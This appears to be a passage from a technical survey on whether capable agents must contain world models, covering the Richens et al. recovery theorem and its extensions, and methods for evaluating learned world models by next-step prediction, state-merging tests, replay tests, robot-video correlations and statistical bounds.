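The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and the action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The coin box doesn't qualify because its coin is hidden, so suppose it has a glass lid, which means "look" now does nothing. Suppose also that the coin is bent, so a flip lands heads with probability 0.3.

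A goal is a sequence of steps that the agent must complete in order. Each step specifies the states the agent must reach or the actions it must take, and whether it must do so now, next or eventually. A goal's depth is its number of steps. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

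The agent takes a goal and a history and returns an action, without randomness. Its failure rate is at most δ (delta) if, for every goal up to a certain depth, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. With δ = 0.2, an agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves half of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or was trained.

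### Finding the switch

An observer wants to know p, the probability that a flip lands heads when the coin shows tails. The observer gives the agent a goal that covers 20 such flips and offers two ways to succeed:

- start with "flip", then get heads at most k times
- start with "look", then get heads more than k times.

The first action only registers the agent's choice. Whenever the coin lands heads, the agent keeps flipping until it shows tails again, and these extra flips don't count. The agent can't influence the number of heads, so the best it can do is pick the likelier alternative. The observer repeats the question for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and notes the first k at which the agent starts with "flip".

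| k | Probability of at most k heads | Probability of more than k heads | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.76 | Look |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | Look |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.39 | Flip |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.23 | Flip |

A perfect agent switches at k = 6, so the observer estimates p as 6/20 = 0.3. The estimate is exactly right by luck, since estimates from 20 flips can only be multiples of 0.05.

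An imperfect agent may pick the less likely alternative, but only if its probability is at least 1 − δ times that of the other. With δ = 0.2, the two probabilities are not that close at any value of k, so the agent still switches at 6. With δ = 0.5, it can choose wrongly at k = 5 or k = 6, so the switch can come anywhere from 5 to 7, and the estimate lies between 0.25 and 0.35.

In general, after m attempts at a transition with probability p, the estimate satisfies

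|estimate − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (m(1 − δ)) )

At the switching point k, the probability of at most k successes and the probability of at least k successes must both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). A version of Chebyshev's inequality then limits how far k can be from the average number of successes, p × m.

For 20 attempts and δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.145, almost three times the largest error that can occur in the example. With 2,000 attempts, it falls to 0.0145. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, one to get into position and one for the result, so the required depth rises from 41 for 20 attempts to 4,001 for 2,000.

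The bound shrinks towards zero for any δ below 1, so even an agent that usually fails at very long goals must have good information about the environment. But an agent can ignore rare events. If a coin landed heads once in 1,000 flips, a perfect agent would bet on no heads in 20 flips, just like an agent that believed heads to be impossible. The two would first choose differently at 693 flips, where at least one heads becomes more likely than none. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents, and agents with limited horizons, need to know only the more common transitions.

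### Agents that look one step ahead

The result doesn't apply to agents that must achieve their goals immediately after their first action. Suppose the coin shows tails and the goal is for it to show heads at the next step. If the agent flips the coin, this shows only that flipping is at least as likely to work as looking. An observer who knows nothing else about the box can't tell whether both actions work 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent.

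Longer goals avoid this problem by having the agent compare the probability of an event with that of its opposite. The two add up to one, so knowing which is larger shows whether the event's probability is above or below one half. A one-step agent can't make this comparison for a single action, because its first action would have to both register the choice and produce the result. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one-step agent's policy is compatible with every value of p from 0 to 1.

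### Agents that are good at some things

The theorem requires the same failure rate for all goals up to the given depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent can't meet this requirement at every depth if it considers only the goal and the present state, because its failure rate will exceed any limit below 1 on some sufficiently long goal. Small weaknesses can add up over a long goal, much as a model's one-step errors add up over a long run.

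But the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of goals for each transition, so an agent can be unreliable on other goals and still reveal p. Lu and colleagues build on this by checking one transition at a time. Their procedure compares getting exactly r successes with getting exactly r + 1. For a perfect agent and 20 flips of the bent coin, it estimates p as 0.31, with an error guaranteed to be at most 0.024, while the earlier bound is 0.10.

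Their bound for imperfect agents includes a term that doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, their upper bound on the error never falls below 0.026, so the bound of Richens and colleagues is tighter for very long goals.

Lu and colleagues' check also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions to certify. An auditor can therefore use it to learn what an agent knows about a well-understood test environment, but not to find a probability that nobody has measured. They tested the check in a 625-cell maze. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they placed these at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check.

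Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does poorly at a set of goals, there is always a wrong model of the environment in which the same behaviour would look competent. An observer who skips the check can therefore be badly misled, because the agent's choices alone don't show whether it is failing in this environment or would succeed in another.

### Randomised agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their choices. The observer now looks for the point where "flip" becomes the more probable first action. This requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chose between the two alternatives by tossing a fair coin would succeed half of the time whatever p was. Its failure rate could never exceed one half, yet the observer could learn nothing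 about p from its choices.

The guarantee is also weaker for a randomised agent, because it can spread its choices over several strategies instead of finding out exactly which is best. For 20 attempts with p = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, Cifuentes' bound is 0.23, compared with 0.11 for an agent without randomness.

Cifuentes then shows that the same bound holds when the agent can't fully observe the state. Surprisingly, this includes environments in which all states look alike. Suppose the box has an opaque lid again and returns "done" after every action. The agent never learns which side of the coin is up, but it can still achieve goals about the coin by choosing randomly between "flip" and "look". Eventually it will have flipped the coin from tails 20 times, and each of those flips had probability p of landing heads. The agent's only real decision is still its first action, and it must know p to get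 that right.

The agent could not have learned p from the box, because every outcome is "done". Somebody would have had to tell it p, or at least whether it had succeeded, and that information would itself be an outcome.

The result changes if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the hidden states. In a box that always returns "done", p makes no difference to any such goal. An agent can therefore be optimal for all of them without knowing p, and an observer can learn nothing about the coin from its policy. Cifuentes gives this case as a counterexample to the idea that competence always reveals the hidden transitions. It is still an open question which transitions an observer could recover when the states look only partly alike.

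This agent lacks nothing it needs for faithfulness, because p has no effect on the interface. The counterexample therefore limits what an observer can learn about the environment's mechanism, but not how well the agent can predict its own outcomes.

### What the goals test

Moving at random works in the opaque box because the goals have no deadline. Cifuentes concludes that the theorem's goals are almost independent of the rest of the world. The agent has to tell which of two events is more likely, but it doesn't have to navigate well. He adds that the result for hidden states might fail if slow agents were penalized.

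This is a serious objection to the broader reading of the theorem. An agent that reliably picks the likelier of "at most k" and "more than k" for every k is in effect answering questions about p, so it is unsurprising that its answers reveal p. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. That follows if "general" means competent at all goals up to a certain depth, because those goals include these comparisons. But a household robot could cook and clean well in many different homes without being able to compare such odds, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

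Richens and colleagues expect other sets of tasks to be sufficient too. The known alternatives are simpler but still rely on comparing odds. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences each, such as getting heads on all of five flips or tails on all of 20. For the bent coin, the first has a probability of 0.0024 and the second 0.0008, so a perfect agent goes for the heads. But it would choose 20 tails over six heads, which have a probability of 0.0007. Together, these choices show that p is between 0.275 and 0.302. Cifuentes proves that this method's error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log m)/m. However, the agent almost always fails whichever sequence it picks, so measuring its failure rate would take thousands of trials.

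The experiments also don't show whether an agent trained without a model has one. Richens and colleagues built agents for random environments with 20 states and five actions, and used comparisons of this simpler kind to recover the probabilities. With the longest goals they tried, the average error was 0.155 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.031 for those that had learned from 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow. But all the agents planned with an explicit model learned from the data, so the experiments show only that an observer can extract a model that the designers put there.

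### Determining, storing and using a model

The theorem supports the claim that the policy *determines* a model, but not that the agent *stores* or *uses* one, though the three claims are easy to confuse.

An agent for the glass box could be a table that lists the right first action for each k from 0 to 20. An observer could see that the action changes at k = 6 and estimate p from that, so the table determines the model. But the value of p, 0.3, appears nowhere in the table, and the agent only looks up an entry, without using p to calculate anything. Whether it stores a model depends on whether information spread across 21 entries counts as one. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

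*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to the second claim. It proves that an agent with low average losses on bets about the results of actions must distinguish certain histories in its memory. In the original coin box, for example, an agent should bet on "heads" after a surplus of "heads" and on "tails" after a surplus of "tails", which it can't do if its memory is the same in both cases. The agent's memory must therefore reflect at least some differences between predictive states, but the result doesn't require it to store the probabilities.

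Researchers have to look inside an agent to test whether it uses a model. They can search a neural network's internal activity for a representation of the environment's state, change that representation, and see whether the agent acts as if the state had changed. This can also reveal an accurate model in an agent that plans badly and therefore fails the theorem's test of competence.

### Predicting what the agent will do elsewhere

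Richens and colleagues also consider agents that are nearly optimal according to their own model rather than in the real environment. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, including its mistakes. An observer might hope to use the recovered model to predict the agent's decisions in new situations.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that this can fail even if the agent has correct beliefs about the effects of all its actions and always maximises its expected reward. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Some patients recover and some don't, and 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure, whichever treatment they receive. The system is then to treat patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit all the original data equally well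 but disagree about these patients:

| | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and a system with the second would choose treatment 0. The two systems would behave identically until the second drug arrives. The data shows how the 40 per cent with naturally good blood pressure respond, but not how the other 60 per cent would respond if a drug improved their blood pressure.

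The observer can sometimes rule out a decision. Suppose 90 per cent of the original patients had good blood pressure, so the observer is unsure only about the other 10 per cent. Suppose also that 27 per cent of all patients had good blood pressure and recovered under treatment 0, and 54 per cent did under treatment 1. With the second drug, treatment 0 could then cure at most 37 per cent and treatment 1 at least 54 per cent, so the system would not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when the observer can rule out a decision. If the system learns that something about the patients has changed, but the observer doesn't know what the system believes the change is, the observer can't rule out any decision.

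These limits are consistent with the recovery theorem. An agent can achieve every goal in its environment if it knows what its own actions do, and giving the second drug isn't one of its actions. If it were, a faithful model would have to include the drug's effects, and the two models in the table could not both be faithful.

Questions about what would have happened otherwise are harder still, as with boxes A and B. Bellot and colleagues consider whether a system believes that its decision would have been equally good for a person from a different group, which is one definition of fairness. They prove that its behaviour is always compatible with both the belief that the decision is perfectly fair and the belief that it is very unfair.

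## Testing a learned model against the real environment

A developer who has a world model can directly compare its predictions with real outcomes, without inferring anything from an agent's choices. The comparison is always incomplete, because the real environment returns one outcome at a time, never the probabilities, and there are more histories than anyone can try. The value of a good result depends mainly on who chooses the actions during the test and whether the model predicts from a real history or from its own earlier predictions.

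### Predicting the next outcome

The simplest test is to give the model a recorded history and the next recorded action, then compare its prediction with the recorded outcome. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in five text-based environments, including SciWorld, a simulated laboratory where the player types commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 57 per cent of SciWorld's outcomes exactly, and 73 per cent after seeing three examples. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 98.6 per cent after training on 40,000 recorded runs. The models also had a full description of SciWorld's starting state, which a player would not have.

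Exact matching makes sense only if the environment has little randomness. In the coin box, after one report of "heads", a faithful model generates another "heads" with probability 0.82. Its outcome matches the real box's with probability 0.82² + 0.18² = 0.70. A model that always generates "heads" at this point matches with probability 0.82, so exact matching ranks it above the faithful model.

Scoring the probability that the model gave to the recorded outcome avoids this problem. In the long run, the average logarithm of that probability is highest when the model gives the true probabilities. At the second look, the faithful model's average loss is 0.68 bits and the memoryless model's is 1 bit. The model that always generates "heads" gives "tails" a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite at the first "tails".

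Text outcomes are also hard to compare, because two different wordings can describe the same situation. Li and colleagues therefore treat their trained model's score of 71 per cent in TextWorld, a family of text adventures, as a lower bound. Other researchers use a language model as a judge. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, GPT-5.2 grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. This method allows for differences in wording, but it grades one outcome at a time, so it doesn't measure how often the model generates each outcome. For example, after ten reports of "heads", both "heads" and "tails" are realistic outcomes of the next look, and no grade for either one shows whether the model generates "tails" once in ten looks or once in two.

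### Correct replies with wrong consequences

A model can predict the next outcome correctly and still lose track of what the action changed. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a system for managing investment funds. For each call, a language model received all the stored data, the call and the code the tool would run. It had to produce the tool's reply and a list of the changes to the data. The researchers got the correct answers by running the real code.

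Seven leading language models, used without extended reasoning, got the data right in 99 to 100 per cent of the calls that changed nothing, but in only 10 to 23 per cent of the calls that changed something. Their overall scores were 32.5 to 42.3 per cent, but even a program that always reported "no changes" would score 25 per cent.

The replies often did not reveal errors in the data. Liu and colleagues looked at calls that should have changed at least three items and for which the model got the data wrong. Four of the seven models still gave exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 per cent of these cases. A test of next outcomes would count these correct replies as successes, and the error would appear only when a later action read the data.

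The data score marks a whole answer wrong if any item is wrong, even though some items, such as the time at which the code ran, can't be predicted from the information supplied. It is also stricter than faithfulness requires, because an error in a log entry that no tool can read never changes an outcome, whereas a wrong account balance affects the next withdrawal. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these errors, so its scores show that models get the state wrong but not how often those errors would affect what an agent observes.

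### Merging and separating histories

A tester can find such hidden errors by comparing the model's predictions after different histories. The model should make the same predictions after two histories if they belong to the same predictive state, and at least one prediction should differ if they don't.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this into a pair of tests for environments without randomness. They show why the tests are needed with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it contains no information about the board. Two positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns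 before a column fills up in one but not the other. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite-state machines, guarantees that for any two states of a minimal machine, some continuation distinguishes them, but this continuation can be long.

The tests therefore use whole continuations instead of single moves. A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1 per cent. The merging test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The separation test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that are possible after only one of them, and rules those continuations out after the other. Both tests are necessary, because the random Connect 4 player treats all histories alike and so passes the merging test perfectly without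 distinguishing any states.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Same-state histories merged | Distinguishing continuations found |
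|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The figures in the second column are rounded, and no transformer was perfect. The researchers also drew the street map that the random-walk transformer's routes implied. Some of its streets pointed in impossible directions, and others would have needed flyovers. The researchers then inserted random errors into correct routes at the transformer's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the transformer's map.

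Part of the difference between the rows comes from the drivers, not the streets. A transformer trained on shortest routes is a joint model, in Baltieri and colleagues' terms, because it predicts a driver and a city together. It can correctly predict that the driver won't take a legal turn that leads away from the destination, but the test counts this as an error. The random walks test the map more fairly because a random walker may take almost any legal turn, and even there the transformer merged only half of the pairs.

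Vafa and colleagues tested the practical consequences by forcing detours, sometimes replacing the transformer's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. With no detours, the transformer trained on shortest routes completed 99 per cent of its trips. It completed 66 per cent when they replaced 1 per cent of the turns, and 6 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent. The transformer trained on random walks still completed all its trips when they replaced 10 per cent of the turns. Its failures to merge histories therefore barely hurt its performance on this task, so a low merging score alone doesn't make a model useless.

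The results for these particular models are now dated. The largest taxi transformer had 1.5 billion parameters, and the language models in a companion test on seating puzzles included GPT-4, which solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 for merging equivalent sets of clues. The method is limited regardless of the model tested, because it requires a known machine with finitely many states and checks which continuations are possible, not how probable they are.

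The same idea works with probabilities if the tester compares distributions. In the coin box, the histories "heads" and "heads, heads, tails" both contain one more "heads" than "tails", so after either history the next look should return "heads" with probability 0.82. A model that relied only on the latest report would give 0.82 after the first history and 0.18 after the second. The tester can find this inconsistency without opening the real box, but must know beforehand that the two histories are equivalent.

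### Comparing the effects of actions

A planner uses a model mainly to predict how its choice of action changes the outcome. If the predictions for two actions err in opposite directions, the predicted difference between them can be wrong even when each prediction is close to the truth.

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tests a learned latent-state model against a simulator, which serves as the real environment. The test runs the same actions from the same starting state in both and compares the effects after five steps. The model predicts lists of numbers instead of physical quantities such as speed, so Vakalis uses a simple formula, fitted to real states, to calculate the quantity of interest from those numbers.

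The test first checks that the formula can recover the present value from the model's representation of a real state, and that it can detect an action's real effect in the representation of the real outcome. If either check fails, a bad result could come from the formula or the representation, so the test supports no conclusion about the model's predictions. The next table gives the scores for Cheetah, a simulated runner, and for a simulated finger that spins an object. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score for an effect is worse than predicting that the action has no effect.

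| Task and model | Present value | Effect, read from the real outcome | Effect, read from the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 trained models) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 trained models) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger, LeWorldModel (3 trained models) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

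In all eleven cases, the model's predicted effect was worse than the effect read from the real outcome with the same formula. In four cases it was clearly worse than predicting no effect, with a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely below zero. For the three LeWorldModels on Cheetah, the predicted change in the whole internal representation pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change (cosine similarity 0.85 to 0.89). But the part of the predicted change that determined the robot's speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A test of the overall error in the internal representation would not have detected this.

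The Cheetah result is less certain than the large negative scores suggest. Even with real outcomes, the formula detected only a small part of the actions' effects, and because it was fitted to real states, it may be inaccurate on the somewhat different numbers the model generates. In the finger task, the formula detected more of the actions' effects with real outcomes, and one of the three models still did worse than predicting no effect.

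Vakalis also compared five sizes of another model, TD-MPC2, on Cheetah. All five predicted rewards well. The largest was among the best at predicting rewards, but it made the largest errors in predicting the robot's movements, and the planner earned by far the lowest return with it. Across the five sizes, larger movement errors went with lower returns (a rank correlation of −0.90). Five sizes of one model on one task can't establish a rule, but they show that a model can predict rewards well and still perform very poorly when used for planning.

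Different tests can reverse a comparison between models. On Cheetah, LeWorldModel's average error in predicting the robot's movements was less than half of TD-MPC2's, but it predicted the effects of actions poorly. Most of a running robot's motion over five steps continues regardless of the next command, so a model that has learned this common motion can have a small average error even if it gets the effects of commands wrong.

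*WALL-SS* (2026), by the X Square Robot Team, makes a similar distinction between two scores for a model that generates video of robot manipulation. "Action following" measures whether different commands from the same starting image lead to distinguishable videos, and "trajectory accuracy" measures whether the robot in the video moves along the correct path. WALL-SS scored 0.290 on action following and 0.539 on trajectory accuracy, compared with 0.044 and 0.202 for Cosmos3-Nano, a general video model. A model that responds strongly to commands but in the wrong direction, as the LeWorldModels did on Cheetah, could still score well on action following.

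All these comparisons, like Resani and Shi's paired training runs, require starting twice from the same state. The X Square team gets close to this with physical robots by moving the robot back to an earlier point and having a person correct the policy's mistake. This gives a failed and a successful attempt from similar situations, which the team treats as only approximately matched.

### Replaying an agent's actions

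Most of the tests so far are open-loop, meaning that the model predicts outcomes for a fixed sequence of actions. In a closed-loop test, a policy chooses actions based on the outcomes the model generates, so an early error can change later actions and lead to histories that no recording contains. Training and evaluation both use a model in a closed loop.

The obvious closed-loop test is to compare an agent's success rate in the model with its success rate in the real environment. This comparison can be very misleading, as *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* shows for ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. An agent attempted 100 tasks in the real game and the same tasks in two simulations. In one, a language model made up the responses based on a prompt describing the environment. The other, Trace2Env, gives a language model rules and examples extracted from 40 recorded runs and keeps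 an explicit record of the current state. The paper repeats the experiment with 40 tasks in SciWorld.

| Environment and simulation | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompt only | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompt only | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

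The last column comes from a replay test, in which the tester repeats the agent's simulated actions in the real environment, from the same starting state, and checks whether they complete the task. Almost none of the agent's successes in the prompted model could be reproduced in the real ALFWorld, even though the agent's success rate in the prompted model (97 per cent) was slightly closer to its real rate (93 per cent) than its success rate in Trace2Env was.

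The paper traces one such failure. The agent typed a "put" command, which ALFWorld doesn't support. The prompted model responded as if the agent had put down a box of tissues, and everything it generated afterwards was consistent with that mistake. Trace2Env correctly responded that nothing had happened. The agent then checked what it was carrying, asked for help, and found the supported command, "move". If this case is typical, much of the gap in ALFWorld may come from a single wrong rule repeated across tasks. The gap in SciWorld is much smaller, at 24 successful replays out of 40 instead of 18, and could easily be chance.

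Ordinary scores for predicting next outcomes barely show such a gap. In seven other environments, the judge's average scores for the same two methods, using the same underlying language model, were 75.9 and 69.5 out of 100.

Li and colleagues, who introduced this form of the test, let seven agents act in a simulation by their trained Qwen2.5-7B. Their averages also show how loosely next-step accuracy and replay success are connected:

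| Environment | Next outcome exactly right | Real success | Simulated success | Replayed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

WebShop, a simulated online shop, has a higher next-step score than TextWorld. But replayed actions in WebShop succeeded only two-thirds as often as the agents did in the real environment, compared with 92 per cent as often in TextWorld. Li and colleagues attribute WebShop's lower ratio mainly to the wide variety of its search results. In TextWorld, many mismatches are only differences in wording.

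Li and colleagues measure consistency by this ratio of replayed success to real success, which can hide errors. In SciWorld, the agent based on GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 37 per cent of the real tasks and 50 per cent of the simulated ones, and 37 per cent of its simulated runs succeeded when replayed. The ratio is 0.99, although at least a quarter of the runs that succeeded in the simulation failed when replayed. The simulation understated the success of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which succeeded in 46 per cent of the simulated tasks but 58 per cent of the replays. The averages in the table look accurate partly because errors in opposite directions cancel.

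A replay can also fail when the model is faithful. Suppose an agent has to leave the coin in the coin box showing heads. It looks once, stops if the report is "heads", and otherwise flips the coin and looks again until the report is "heads". The coin then shows heads with probability 0.9, both in the real box and in a faithful model. But a replay repeats a fixed list of looks and flips, whatever the new reports are. The coin lands differently in the real box, so it ends up showing heads only half of the time, and a perfect model gets a consistency ratio of 0.56.

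The replay test therefore suits environments that respond the same way every time, as ALFWorld and many computer programs nearly do. The tester can make it stricter there by comparing every outcome in the replay with the simulated one, instead of only the final result. If the environment's responses are partly random, the tester has to run the agent afresh in the real and simulated environments and compare how often each kind of run occurs.

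### Robot policies in generated video

Physical randomness prevents an exact replay of a robot's run, so researchers run the same policy in the video model and on the real robot and compare the results. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight policies that other researchers had already tried on real robots for the RoboArena benchmark. Each simulated run began with the first camera images of a real run. From then on, the policy received only generated images, and the video model received only the policy's actions. GPT-4o scored each of the 4,186 resulting 30-second videos from 0 to 5.

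The policies' average scores in simulation had a correlation of 0.989 with their scores on real robots. The simulations took about 100 hours on a single H100 chip, which is very little compared with thousands of runs on physical robots.

The scoring rule contributed to this result. Objects sometimes vanish from the generated video, and Jeon and colleagues didn't want to blame the policy for that. If the video goes wrong while the robot is handling the right object, the run scores 4 out of 5. If it goes wrong at the moment of contact, the run scores 3. This is a reasonable way to rank policies, but the score partly corrects for errors in the world model. When the judge reported only success or failure in the video, the correlation fell to 0.901. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the correlation was 0.944 using the graded score and 0.876 using only success or failure.

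Another of their experiments shows that the correlation can depend little on physical accuracy. They edited the starting images so that the robot appeared to be in an extreme place, such as a spacecraft, an underwater station or a mine tunnel, and ran the policies again. The scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the results from the original scenes, so policies that scored well in the original scenes also tended to score well when the background changed. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the method could evaluate policies for such places before deployment, but nobody ran the robots there, so the experiment can't show that the model predicts what would happen in them.

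*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an equally high correlation of 0.99, but with success in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator, rather than on real robots. The correlation therefore cannot reveal errors in LIBERO itself. PrimeSim learned from 30,110 hours of recordings and led four of the five parts of a benchmark for action-conditioned models, but Davies and colleagues acknowledge that it still trails other models in fine-grained local calibration. Such small errors matter in manipulation, where a few millimetres can determine whether a gripper closes on a handle or beside it.

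The X Square team compares simulated and real robot outcomes more directly. It runs a frozen policy in WALL-SS and on the physical robot from matched tasks and situations, and the simulated run receives no real images or actions after the start. The team reports that the success rates were well calibrated and that successive versions of a policy ranked in the same order in the model as on the real robot. Calibration is a stronger claim than correlation because it requires the rates themselves to agree.

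Testers can also compare matched runs one pair at a time, but even a faithful model will not agree with the real robot in every pair. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts from the same start, and chance determines which ones. Two attempts on the real robot then have the same result with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A perfect model should therefore agree with the robot in 82 per cent of pairs, and a higher figure would be suspicious. Testers need repeated real runs from the same start to know how much agreement to expect.

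A model's predictions should be scored separately on failed attempts. If 95 per cent of the grasps in a test set succeed, a model that always predicts success will be right about 95 per cent of them and wrong about every failure. The X Square team deliberately keeps missed grasps, dropped objects and collisions in its training data, so that the model learns that an object stays where it is when the gripper closes without touching it. Checking whether the model has learned this requires a test set that includes failed grasps.

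### Why a high correlation can hide wrong probabilities

Correlation measures how closely the points in a graph lie to a straight line, whatever the line's slope and height. Suppose eight policies have real success rates of 10, 20, 30 per cent and so on up to 80, and a model always predicts half the real rate plus 40 percentage points. The correlation is exactly 1, but the model predicts 45 per cent for the worst policy instead of 10.

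A high correlation is also easier to get when the policies differ greatly. Suppose a model's success rates are off by about 5 percentage points in either direction, independently of the real rates. The expected correlation is about 0.98 if the real rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, but only 0.45 if their standard deviation is 2.5 points, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases. A developer comparing this week's policy with last week's is usually in the second situation.

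Li and colleagues' figures for ALFWorld give a correlation of 0.99 between the seven agents' success rates in the real game and in the Qwen simulation, as high as RoboWorld's. But the GPT-4-turbo agent succeeded in 74 per cent of the real tasks and only 63 per cent of the simulated ones. Its success rate was higher than the GPT-4.1 agent's in the real game but lower in the simulation.

A correlation calculated from only a few policies is uncertain. If we treat RoboWorld's eight policies as a random sample from a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.989 runs from 0.94 to 0.998. For the correlation of 0.901, which is based on success or failure alone, it runs from 0.54 to 0.98. More runs of the same eight policies would make each policy's score more precise, but wouldn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only eight policies.

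An average over tasks can hide errors too. If a policy always succeeds at opening drawers and always fails at pouring water, but the model predicts the reverse, the average success rate is 50 per cent in both the model and the real environment. A developer choosing between finished policies may need only a ranking by average success. Training a policy inside the model requires accurate individual success probabilities, because the policy learns from them and will exploit the errors.

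### What a finite number of tests can certify

Suppose a model passes n independent test runs without an error. If its true error rate per run were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean test a 5 per cent chance is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and for large n this is close to 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can then state with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than that.

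| Runs without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

The runs must be independent, and predictions from the same run usually aren't independent of each other. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* bases the statistics for its terminal test on the 76 recorded runs, not on the 354 predictions drawn from them. If a model made no errors in such a test, the appropriate upper limit on its error rate would be 3.9 per cent per run, not 0.8 per cent per prediction.

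The limit also applies only to the distribution of starting situations and the policy used in the test runs. The memoryless model of the coin box would pass any number of tests if the agent flipped the coin after every look. A dummy keypad would pass nearly any test in which nobody knows the code.

We can calculate how quickly the guarantee weakens when the policy changes. If no run is more than c times as likely under the new policy as under the tested one, the new error rate is at most c times the old one. Suppose a tester chooses between two actions at random at every step, in an environment without randomness, and finds no error in 1,000 runs. A new policy that always makes a definite choice takes its chosen action with probability 1 instead of 1/2, so c doubles with every step. For runs of five steps, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.3 to 9.6 per cent. For runs of nine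 steps, it exceeds 100 per cent, so the guarantee is useless. Training a policy inside a model changes the policy in this way, so a test from before the training is weak evidence about the model's errors afterwards.

When outcomes are random, a single run can rarely prove an error, so the tester has to compare frequencies. Estimating a probability near 0.5 to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 9,600 runs from the same history. After ten steps, the coin box has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible histories. Testing just the next look after each of them would take about 567 million runs, even if the tester could produce every history at will, and each further step triples the number. In ALFWorld, Trace2Env's rules list 15 kinds of action, which gives about 577 billion sequences of ten actions, not counting the different objects each action can involve.

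A tester who knows something about the environment's structure needs far fewer tests. In the coin box, a tester who knows that only the surplus of "heads" matters has 21 cases to check after ten steps instead of 59,049, and checking those 21 takes about 200,000 runs. If the tester knows a limit on the number of hidden states, a finite set of sequences is enough to prove that two machines are equal. But the tests can't supply this knowledge, because a box that behaved differently after 100 consecutive looks would pass all 200,000 runs.

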